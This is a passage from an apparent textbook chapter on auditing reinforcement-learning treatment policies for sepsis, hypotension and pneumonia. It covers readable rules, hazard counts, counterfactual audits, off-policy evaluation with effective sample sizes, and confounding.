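The classic example of an error found by reading a model's rules comes from a model that predicted risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models was a set of readable rules, and according to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

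The pattern in the data was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home people who badly needed that care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the modellers spotted the rule and the doctors explained it at the next project meeting. Anyone could see that the rule was odd, but explaining it took knowledge of how hospitals handle these patients.

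The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, it ranked a patient who died above a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The team assumed the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to correct it. But they rejected the network because they could not tell what other similar patterns it had learned.

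Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It calculates the probability of death $p$ from a sum of separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one variable raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of variables. A doctor can look through the 56 terms as graphs. The model was slightly more accurate than the black boxes the team tried on the same data. It again linked asthma to a lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. In pneumonia records from 1989, Lengerich and colleagues found apparent reductions in the odds of death of more than 30% for chest pain, 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung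 disease.

A team can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma adds risk. Clinicians have to judge how much risk to add, because the records show only how asthma patients fared under the care they received. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

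The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believe. If special treatment had instead exaggerated a risk that everyone expected, readers would probably have accepted the rule.

### How 102,844 hours became 19 groups

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of reading to a whole treatment policy for low blood pressure. They took 15,653 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, split each stay into hourly blocks for up to the first 72 hours, and set aside a quarter of the stays for testing. In the remaining stays, mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg in 102,844 hourly blocks.

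The team then looked for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. An algorithm picked the 20 variables that best predicted the doctors' treatments, and the team added others that clinicians considered important. The similarity of two patients with records $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\lVert w\odot x-w\odot x'\rVert^2\right)$$

where the weights $w$ make some variables count more than others. The algorithm chose the weights that best predicted treatment, so patients count as similar if they match on the things that doctors seemed to respond to. Identical patients score 1, and the team treated patients as neighbours if they scored at least 0.95. A treatment was an option for a patient if at least 20 neighbours had received it. Hours with two or more options became decision points. For all other hours, the policy leaves current practice in place.

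Next, a clustering algorithm started with all the decision points in one group and split it repeatedly. It split a group when the average of any variable differed by more than one standard deviation between patients on different treatments, because the treatments were then probably going to different kinds of patients. A difference just under that limit can still matter clinically. The algorithm also split groups that patients often left and re-entered within three time steps, because such loops could let the learning algorithm put off a death indefinitely. The team calls the resulting 19 groups decision regions and numbers them from the highest average blood pressure to the lowest.

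In each region the policy chooses among four actions: no treatment, fluids only, vasopressors only, or both. It does not specify doses or particular drugs. Across the cohort, doctors gave no treatment in 83% of hours, fluids alone in 3%, vasopressors alone in 12%, and both in 2%. Consecutive hours in one region count as a single visit, labelled with everything the patient received during it. "Both" therefore includes visits in which the patient got fluids first and a vasopressor several hours later.

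The team learned three policies, each with a different reward:

- The blood pressure reward runs from −1 to 0 at each step and is higher if the patient moves to a region with a higher average pressure. Death scores −1.
- The mortality reward is minus the observed death rate for that region and treatment. If 30 of 100 patients who got vasopressors in a region died, choosing vasopressors there scores −0.3.
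- The survival reward is 1 if the patient is alive 30 days after admission to intensive care and 0 otherwise.

The survival reward is closest to what patients care about, but it comes long after the treatment and depends on many other factors. A reader can compare three policies side by side to see which recommendations change with the goal.

### What inspection found

The three policies' recommendations were mostly the same, and somewhat more cautious than the doctors' choices. Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were the doctors' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, but the policies recommended them in only 7 or 8. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible because studies suggest that intensive-care units overuse fluids. This evidence supports giving less fluid more strongly than it supports giving fewer vasopressors.

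In region 2, blood pressure is only slightly low, and the patients' lactate, urine output and oxygen needs look unremarkable. Doctors tended to give vasopressors anyway. The mortality and survival policies recommend no treatment, which seems sensible. The blood pressure policy recommends vasopressors, as one would expect, because it was rewarded for raising blood pressure. The disagreement here is therefore about the goal of treatment, and a team can settle it by discussing what it wants for these patients.

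Regions 6 and 7 are more puzzling. Patients in region 6 have already had a lot of fluid and vasopressors and need a high concentration of oxygen, so more fluid could end up in their lungs. Patients in region 7 have already had high doses of vasopressors. Doctors mostly gave either vasopressors alone or both treatments, while the policies tend to recommend both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm gives less weight to earlier doses than doctors do, and suggest looking at similar cases. The way visits are labeled may also contribute. A patient who stays longer in a region has more time to receive both treatments, so the label "both" may partly reflect the length of the visit.

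Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the lowest blood pressure, who also have high lactate. Doctors were split between the options, and two of the policies, including the blood pressure policy, recommend no treatment. This is especially odd for the blood pressure policy, because vasopressors raise blood pressure and its reward increases with blood pressure. The records must contain treated patients who did worse than untreated ones, perhaps because doctors treated the sickest patients (confounding).

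The team also reviewed individual cases in which the policy and the doctor disagreed. In two of the three published examples, the patient's blood pressure had probably dropped because of sedation for a breathing tube. Neither sedation nor the breathing tube is among the study's variables, so the policy can't distinguish these patients from others with the same measurements.

### How much the low-blood-pressure study proves

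Zhang and colleagues developed the policy and reviewed it themselves. The paper credits the chart review to one author and the interpretation to all of them, and it reports no outside panel. Nobody planted errors in the policy, so the study cannot show what share of errors a reader would find. It does show that clinicians can discuss a policy of this size region by region and identify recommendations that deserve a closer look.

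The team read the doctors' notes for 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the recommendation, but the notes did not resolve the disagreements. They contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" and "trend serum lactate", but no reasons for the specific choices. Other clinicians had to guess whether a doctor had acted on information that was not available to the policy.

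The policy's estimated advantage rose from 0.15 to 0.37 after the changes clinicians prompted, but the team probably measured both figures on the same test patients. An earlier version of the study, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), has 33 regions and 111 variables but the same split of 11,739 stays for training and 3,914 for testing. The team doesn't mention a fresh set of patients for the final check in either version. If the team saw the test results before making the changes, the final score may be too favourable.

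The scale also seems to have changed. Current practice scored −1.11 in the 2021 version and −0.67 in the 2022 version, so the two gains are hard to compare. The two versions also define the patients differently. The 2021 version includes patients whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) fell below 90, and the 2022 version requires at least three mean pressures below 65, yet both report exactly 15,653 stays. A review team should ask the developers which definition is right, since it determines who the policy is for.

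Later work from the same group makes the method stricter. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, describe the 2022 approach as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. Their own algorithm recommends a treatment $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$n(s,a)\ge N \quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q(s,a)\ge \hat V(s)$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times doctors gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, $N$ is the minimum number the team sets, $\hat Q$ is the estimated result of the treatment and $\hat V$ is the estimated result of current practice. For example, suppose 140 of 200 patients in a state survived (70%), including 67 of the 90 who got vasopressors (74%) and 11 of the 12 who got fluids (92%). With a minimum of 50, the algorithm can recommend vasopressors but not fluids, despite their higher survival rate, because only 12 patients got them. If no treatment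 qualifies, the algorithm outputs "defer" and the doctor decides.

This method gives reviewers a short list of proposed changes to current practice and a mathematical limit on how much worse the new policy is likely to be. The limit accounts for chance variation in the records but not for differences between patients that the records don't capture. A version for continuous measurements looks up similar patients each time, so it has no list to read.

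### Four dangerous situations

A team can also define dangerous decisions in advance and count how often a policy makes them. This requires only the policy's recommendations, so nobody has to understand how the policy works. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinical experts helped define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The team looked for these hazards at 984,269 time points in the Boston records.

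| Patient's situation | Hazardous decision | Time points in this situation | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure (a rough sign of too little fluid) | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
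| Mean pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained and high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors for three of the hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for the other hazard, withholding fluid from patients who seemed to need it. The team repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure limits, a useful precaution because no exact limit separates safe from unsafe.

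Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a reward that counted survival as before but subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, probably because it treated more cases of low blood pressure.

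Retraining reduced hazardous recommendations only slightly. The new policy still makes them at 1.9% of time points, because a penalty lowers the score of a hazardous decision but does not rule it out. A team that is sure a decision is always wrong can block it outright. These counts come from the training records, so they do not show how the new policy would do with other patients. Retraining also lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Part of that drop is automatic, since the new score includes the penalties. The original estimate of 99.5 is also hard to take at face value, because the maximum is 100.

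The doctors' own figures cast some doubt on the definitions of "unsafe" decisions. The doctors left more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure largely untreated. These patients tended to have lower lactate and less organ damage than the treated ones, so the doctors may have judged that they could tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients, whom the researchers had tried to exclude. Similarly, some patients with brain injuries or bleeding in the brain need an unusually high blood pressure. A count of "unsafe" decisions therefore includes some good ones. The researchers did not assess what happened to the patients afterwards. Festor and colleagues, some of whom had developed the AI Clinician, also name hazards that they did not test, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure.

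### Changing one measurement at a time

Counting hazards in the records covers only situations that occurred. A counterfactual audit can test others by changing a patient's recorded measurements and observing how the recommendation changes. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, designed one to test whether a model has learned that very sick patients should get less treatment. A model may learn this because doctors stop vasopressors when they switch a dying patient to comfort care, and the records do not mark the switch.

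They tested two black boxes. The first imitates doctors and uses each patient's earlier treatments as an input. The second, which they built to avoid the problem, uses only the patient's measurements. The first looked better by the usual standards. Its average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 versus 63.4).

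In the first of the audit's three parts, Ren and Liao added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function. They assumed creatinine should hardly affect the doses. The imitating model's recommendations changed about twice as much as the other model's (0.060 versus 0.032 on their scale). A reviewer might not accept the assumption, since failing kidneys affect how a patient copes with fluid.

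The second part tests the response to lactate. For each patient, the audit sets lactate to the same level $\ell$ in all six four-hour blocks that the model sees and leaves everything else unchanged. It then averages the recommended treatment over $n$ patients:

$$\bar A(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \pi\big(s_i^{(\ell)}\big)\right\rVert$$

Here $s_i^{(\ell)}$ is the altered record of patient $i$, and the vertical bars combine the fluid and vasopressor doses into one number. Ren and Liao repeated this for 15 levels of lactate. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. The second model increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total. The imitating model reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly restored it, which is the error the audit was meant to catch.

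In the third part, blood pressure falls in ten steps, first on its own and then while heart rate and lactate rise. A good policy should raise the vasopressor dose faster in the second case, because the patient is clearly in shock. The second model did so, but the imitating model treated both cases almost alike. On a later dataset from the same hospital, it recommended lower doses for the sicker patients.

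This is good evidence that the usual scores can miss a dangerous pattern, but weaker evidence that the second model is safe. Ren and Liao designed both the audit and the model that passed it, and the results for lactate and blood pressure come from a single training run of each model. The lactate test combines the two treatments, so a rise in one could mask a fall in the other. Averages can also mask a group of patients for whom the advice changes in the wrong direction. Some altered patients may be medically impossible, such as one with extremely high lactate and otherwise normal results. And because the audit measures agreement with guidelines, it would fail a policy that correctly departs from them. Ren and Liao call the audit a necessary screen and say that policies that pass still need testing in patients.

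### Comparing predicted courses with charts

Clinicians can also review individual cases from a policy they cannot read. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. The system includes a model of how patients move from one state to the next, which can simulate a patient's course under the recommended doses. The team selected patients for whom the recommendation was rare and aggressive, or the predicted outcome was surprisingly good. They simulated five courses for each patient and compared them with the chart.

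One woman was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors had almost stopped fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours with a vasopressor. Doctors had made that choice only 6 of the 632 times they saw a patient in this state, and it would have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five generated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of getting the vasopressor, which no doctor would allow.

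Another patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. In every generated course, he received modest doses of fluid and vasopressors and was alive after 90 days. He actually died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The policy had no information about the cancer, and neither fluid nor vasopressors could have treated it.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether these were isolated cases. Among the generated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Comparing individual patients with their charts had uncovered a fault in the whole model that none of the four hazards would have revealed. The charts were informative here because the question was what was wrong with the patient, whereas the 50 charts in the low-blood-pressure study were much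 less help in explaining why a doctor had chosen a treatment.

### Which errors each method misses

Checking the low-blood-pressure policy against the four hazards of Festor and colleagues would have caught some of its problems. "No treatment" in regions 17 and 18 counts as hazardous for every patient with a mean pressure below 55. A hazard count includes such recommendations even if reviewers might let them pass because they seem understandable.

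The same hazards would not flag the combined treatment in regions 6 and 7, because the hazard for excess fluid applies only at a mean pressure of 75 or more and all patients in these regions are below 65. A clinician who sees that these patients have already had large doses and need a lot of oxygen can raise the problem without having thought of it beforehand. The asthma rule is similar, since nobody on the project had listed "asthma appears to protect patients" as something to test for.

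Running test cases is better than reading the rule for finding faults that arise from several parts of a policy together. A reader who approves each line separately may not notice that treatment drops as a patient gets sicker and moves from one line to the next. Gradually lowering a test patient's blood pressure makes the drop visible if someone looks at every step. Ren and Liao summarise the ten steps with a straight line, which could hide a sudden drop at the lowest pressures.

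If the policy is short, the team can also check it against a list of hazards without running it on any patients. Suppose a leaf recommends no treatment for everyone over 70 with a lactate below 2. No question on the path to that leaf is about blood pressure, so the leaf includes a 75-year-old with a mean pressure of 50, even if the records contain no such patient. The team can add a question about blood pressure or send these patients to a doctor. With a black box, the team would find this gap only if someone tried that case.

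## Checking how much data stands behind each recommendation

A recommendation can make clinical sense and pass every hazard check but still rest on very few patients. Suppose only 8 of the 100 patients in a leaf received the drug it recommends. The records show how the drug worked only in those 8, but the recommendation would read the same if 80 had received it.

The algorithm can also recommend a rare treatment because of luck. It picks the treatment with the best results in the leaf, and results from small groups vary most by chance. If 30% of these patients die whatever treatment they get, there is about a one-in-four chance that at most one of the 8 treated patients dies. The drug would then seem to have cut the death rate to 12.5% or less. With 80 treated patients, a death rate that low would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

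### Overlap

Overlap is the condition that similar patients in the data received each treatment being compared. Matsson states it formally for a patient with history $h$ and a treatment $a$:

$$\pi(a\mid h)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \mu(a\mid h)>0$$

Here $\pi(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the new policy gives this patient treatment $a$, and $\mu(a\mid h)$ is the probability under current practice. The condition therefore limits the policy to treatments that doctors sometimes gave to such patients. It is a weak condition, because a treatment that one such patient in 1,000 received satisfies it. A team would need many thousands of similar patients to learn anything about that treatment.

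Overlap can also fail inside a leaf. The 8 patients who got the drug may all be under 50, while half of the patients in the leaf are over 70. The line then recommends the drug for patients over 70 even though none of them received it. A review team can check for this with a small table that compares the 8 treated patients with the other 92 on age, severity and main diagnosis.

### Weighting the patients who match

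Off-policy evaluation means estimating from old records how patients would have fared under a new policy. One common method, importance sampling, counts patients more heavily if their treatment matched the new policy. For a single decision, the weight of a patient in state $s$ who received treatment $a$ is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

A sparse rule normally recommends a single treatment, so the numerator of the ratio is 1 for patients who got that treatment and 0 for everyone else. In the example, doctors gave the drug to 8 of 100 patients, so $\mu$ is 0.08 and each of the 8 has a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5. Each treated patient counts as 12.5 patients in the leaf, and the other 92 have a weight of 0.

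The estimate is then the weighted average of the outcomes $R_i$:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If 2 of the 8 died, the estimated death rate under the new rule is (2 × 12.5)/(8 × 12.5) = 25%. A simpler version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average if the probabilities are correct, but it can give absurd values on a single dataset. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but gives steadier results. Sivaraman and colleagues used this method to compare their sepsis policy with the original clinicians.

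The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the leaf is (8 × 12.5)² / (8 × 12.5²) = 10,000/1,250 = 8. The exact 95% interval for 2 deaths among 8 patients runs from about 3% to 65%. If 30 of the 100 patients in the leaf died overall, the rule seems to lower the death rate from 30% to 25%, but the data are compatible with a drug that prevents nearly all deaths or one that doubles them. One more death among the 8 would have raised the estimate to 37.5% and made the rule appear to raise the death rate. With 20 deaths among 80 treated patients, the estimate would still be 25%, but the interval would run from about 16% to 36%.

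Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size further. If one patient has a weight of 91 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size for these ten patients is about 1.2.

In a single leaf, $\mu$ can be calculated as a simple fraction. For most policies, developers have to estimate it with a model of how doctors choose treatments, and errors in that model carry over into the weights. In a simulation where Matsson knew the true probabilities, the errors in the weights grew with each additional decision.

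### Several decisions in a row

For a patient who goes through decisions $t=0,\dots,T$, the weight is the product of the ratios:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Under a fixed rule, one decision that differs from the rule makes the product zero. Suppose doctors follow the rule in 80% of decisions, independently each time. About 5% of patients will match it through 13 decisions, and about 1% through 20. If doctors follow it half the time, an average of one patient in 8,192 will match it through all 13 decisions.

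Gottesman and colleagues found this problem in the sepsis records described earlier. Their test data held 3,855 patients with an average stay of 13 four-hour blocks. On average, only 25 patients had received the learned policy's recommendation every time, so the effective sample size was at most 25. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched more patients, but still only 167.

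The patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks, because a short stay has fewer chances for a mismatch. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about patients who need days of treatment. Under one of the estimators, the same selection made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seem better than both the learned policy and the doctors, because the only patients who matched it had received neither treatment and were at low risk to begin with.

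Instead of using weights, some developers plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose, and judge the policy good if mortality is lowest where the gap is zero. Such a plot provides almost no evidence that a policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for random doses and for no treatment, and got similar curves. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were so small that the gap was nearly the same as the dose given, so the curves mostly show confounding by severity.

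Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, keeps all the patients. It trains a model $\hat q(s,a)$ to predict the total future reward of a patient in state $s$ who gets treatment $a$ now and the policy's choices afterwards. The model learns in rounds. In each round, its target for one recorded step of care is

$$r+\gamma\,\hat q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step, $s'$ is the patient's next state, $\pi(s')$ is what the policy would do there, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Repeating this carries the final outcome back to earlier decisions. The method gives an answer even where no similar patient received $\pi(s')$, but that answer is then the model's guess. Doubly robust estimates combine the model with a weighted correction, as in the scores used to learn trees.

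### Two evaluations from 2026

Even a large registry can leave little data for evaluating a policy. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke in 44,894 Korean patients. Each patient had just two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six treatment options. But doctors chose the most common option 35 times as often as the rarest. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, below the 10% rule of thumb.

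Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, and also used it to check another common shortcut, reporting the value that the learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. Over about 450 training runs, those values were 5 to 131 times as high as the ones from fitted Q-evaluation, so a review team should not accept them as an evaluation.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight candidate doses of fluids and vasopressors, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best expected outcome. The team tested this policy on held-out records from 500 patients. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival) with small deductions for long stays. The 95% interval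 for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300.

The weights are less encouraging. By the end of the stays, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The team had limited the ratio for each decision to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit one of those limits. About 0.12 of the 0.21 advantage comes from the fitted model's predictions. The rest comes from the weighted correction, which depends on fewer and fewer patients as the stays go on. The interval also excludes uncertainty from training the models, because the team held them fixed.

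The same method gave a policy of random doses a value of −1.498, which is impossible on this scale, while fitted Q-evaluation gave it +0.395. Pei and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not present the result as an effect on mortality. They also show that imitation alone does not solve them. Their separate numerical model, trained only to copy clinicians, had an effective sample size of 2.46 because small differences from the estimated current practice multiply over a stay.

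Matsson found the same problem in rheumatoid arthritis. Giving every treatment at least a 1% chance of being chosen meant that one mismatch no longer excluded a patient, but it raised the effective sample size only from 3 to 5.

| Policy | Patients in the evaluation | Effective sample size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, learned policy | 3,855 | At most 25 | Gottesman and colleagues |
| Sepsis, doctors' most common treatment | 3,855 | At most 167 | Gottesman and colleagues |
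| Rheumatoid arthritis, learned policy | 779 | 3 | Matsson |
| Stroke, learned policy | 44,894 | About 94 | Rhee |
| Sepsis, language model with selection | 500 | 1.9 | Pei and colleagues |

The choice of method can also change which policy looks best. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the performance of learning algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation measure and how researchers set up the problem. Developers who try several measures and report only one can therefore make a weak policy look good, perhaps without meaning to. The review team should ask for the results on every measure tried, with the effective sample size next to each estimate.

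### Looking at the patients who drive an estimate

When a few patients determine the result, clinicians can look at them one by one. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, worked out how to find them. The influence of an observation $j$ is the relative change in the estimated value when the evaluator leaves it out:

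$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

An observation's influence is the relative change in the estimate when that observation is left out. Observations with an influence above 5% go to a clinician. In the leaf with eight treated patients, two of whom died, the estimated death rate is 25%. Leaving out one of the deaths lowers it to 14%, an influence of 43%, and leaving out a survivor raises it to 29%, an influence of 14%. All eight patients are therefore above the limit, and a clinician could read their charts in an afternoon.

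The team tried the method on data from 346 intensive-care patients treated for low blood pressure, covering 6,863 steps of care. The policy under evaluation recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar patient states. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the six steps that exceeded the limit, looking at the patient's blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness before and after each one.

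One of these steps alone changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's recorded blood pressure had suddenly plunged, and nobody had treated it. But the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable pressure, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another case, a patient got much worse but the treatment appeared in the record only at the next step, which the doctor put down to a wrong time stamp. The team replaced the odd reading with the last normal one and moved the treatments in the second case one step earlier. After these corrections, neither step was influential any more.

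If the clinician finds an artefact, the team can correct or remove it and recalculate the estimate, limit the estimate to patients the artefact does not affect, or declare the estimate unreliable. No clinician is needed when an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, because the records then cannot support the evaluation.

In simulated cancer patients, where the true value was known, the method flagged nothing when the estimate was within 1% of the truth. It flagged a dead end of this kind when the estimate was off by 38%, and atypical patients when it was off by 23%. It also flagged typical patients when the estimate was off by 8%, and a clinician could have confirmed that those cases were sound. The intensive-care test is harder to interpret because the corrections made the estimate less dependent on two readings, but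 nobody knows whether they brought it closer to the truth.

Someone reading the chart can judge whether a measurement is plausible, whether events happened in the recorded order and whether the patient belongs in the group. A clinician may also learn from the notes that a patient was switched to comfort care, which the data do not mark. Ren and Liao cite studies in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%.

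Clinicians cannot tell from a chart how the same patient would have done on another treatment, or from eight sound charts whether the next eight patients would do as well. The method can also miss an error shared by many patients, because leaving out any one of them barely changes the estimate. Clinicians should judge each case before they learn which way it moves the result, since knowing this may sway them. If a team corrects only the cases that count against its policy, the estimate will drift upwards.

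Which patients are influential also depends on the estimator. In the cancer simulation, the most influential patients differed across three versions of importance sampling applied to the same data. The team should therefore review the cases behind the estimate it intends to use.

Matsson describes a way to find which kinds of patients lack data. A model of current practice selects about ten real patients as typical cases, and the team compares what doctors and the new policy would do for each. For one typical case at the start of sepsis treatment, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors much more aggressively than doctors did. The estimated value for patients like this one was also less certain than for a healthier group. A clinician can then ask whether the aggressive treatment is medically sound, knowing that the records provide little evidence on the question.

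### What to do when the data are thin

A team can merge a thin leaf with a neighbouring one. Suppose the neighbour also holds 100 patients, of whom 40 received the drug and 4 of those died. Each leaf contributes half the patients, so the right estimate of the death rate with the drug is the average of 25% and 10%, which is 17.5%. Keeping the original weights of 12.5 and 2.5 for treated patients in the two leaves gives this answer, with an effective sample size of about 27 instead of 48. Without the weights, the merged leaf would show 6 deaths among 48 treated patients, or 12.5%, which is too low because 40 of the 48 come from the leaf where patients do better.

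Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this point for datasets that evaluators receive in condensed form. If a merged record combines patients with different weights for the same treatment, the data may not determine the policy's value, and collecting more of the same data cannot fix that. A team can still merge two lines of a rule to shorten it, but it should keep the original patient details for the evaluation.

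Falling back on current practice is safer if the leaf's patients really differ. The algorithm of Sharma and colleagues does this when a leaf has fewer than a minimum number of treated cases. That minimum has to be high enough to be useful. Even with 20 treated patients, 5 of whom died, the 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 9% to 49%. The team should also count patients rather than hours, since ten hours from one patient are not ten independent cases.

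Pei and colleagues used a gradual fallback at a second hospital, where they had 571 patients and evaluated only vasopressor doses. They mixed each new policy $q$ with the estimated current practice $\mu$:

$$\pi=\mu+\lambda\,(q-\mu)$$

The researchers chose the largest mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for which the effective sample size in a validation group stayed at 10% or more, with at least ten patients, and no patient carried more than about a tenth of the weight. They lowered $\lambda$ further in any patient state where a ratio would exceed 20. With this much data behind the policy, its estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so there was no longer clear evidence that it was better. The mixing may not explain the whole drop, because the hospital and the treatment options had also changed.

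Mixing can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the leaf with 100 patients, setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 raises the share who get the drug from 8% to 26.4%. Treated patients have a weight of 3.3 and untreated ones 0.8, and the effective sample size rises from 8 to about 68. The estimated death rate is 29%, a fifth of the way from 30% to 25%. All the evidence that the drug helps still comes from the same 8 patients, so the larger effective sample size doesn't justify giving the drug to everyone in the leaf.

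The rule can also abstain and leave the decision to the doctor. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, by Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, finds a set of policies that score almost equally well and abstains for patients on whom those policies disagree. This would suit the breast cancer trial, where two rules with nearly the same score recommended different treatments for 14% of patients. The method values an abstention at slightly more than a random guess. A doctor presumably does better than that, so a clinical version could reasonably abstain more often. The tests so far use synthetic data.

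A readable rule can easily include abstention, as a line that reads "doctor decides". The team should check how many patients such lines cover and how ill those patients are. A policy that abstains for most of the sickest patients may be safe, but it offers little help where doctors are most uncertain.

### The price of staying close to current practice

All these remedies bring the policy closer to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this, advising developers to consider only treatments that doctors have used and policies that resemble theirs. This makes a policy easier to test but leaves less room for improvement, as with the policies limited to common treatments. For example, a policy might avoid the rare drug in the leaf even if it saves lives, because 8 patients are too few to show that it does.

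A readable policy can ease this conflict if the team tests it one line at a time. Suppose the new policy changes treatment in a single leaf and keeps current practice everywhere else. Every ratio outside that leaf is then 1, so a 13-decision stay with one visit to the leaf loses no more data than a single decision would. Data loss still compounds when a patient returns to the leaf several times, and testing lines separately does not show how they work together. But the team learns which changes have enough patients behind them, which a single score for the whole policy would hide. The team can then test a promising line with too few patients in a randomised trial, where about half of the next 100 patients would get the drug instead of 8.

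## Testing whether hidden differences between patients explain the result

A recommendation based on hundreds of patients' records can still be wrong because of confounding. If doctors acted on information missing from the records, collecting more records of the same kind will not remove the confounding.

### A sensible rule that raises the death rate

Suppose a leaf holds 1,000 patients whose mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg after 30 mL/kg of fluid, and the rule recommends a vasopressor for all of them. In the records, 500 got the drug and 500 did not. Of the 1,000, 350 were already dying of conditions such as advanced cancer. The database does not show which ones, but doctors could tell at the bedside and usually did not give them the drug.

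| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 400 patients, 25% died | 250 patients, 20% died |
| Dying | 100 patients, 85% died | 250 patients, 80% died |
| All | 500 patients, 37% died | 500 patients, 50% died |

The drug adds 5 points of risk in both groups, but an algorithm is given only the bottom row, where the drug appears to lower the death rate by 13 points. It appears to help because only 20% of the treated patients were dying, compared with 50% of the untreated ones. The death rate is 60 points higher among dying patients, so this difference alone lowers the treated patients' death rate by 0.30 × 60 = 18 points. Subtracting the 5 points of harm leaves an apparent benefit of 13 points.

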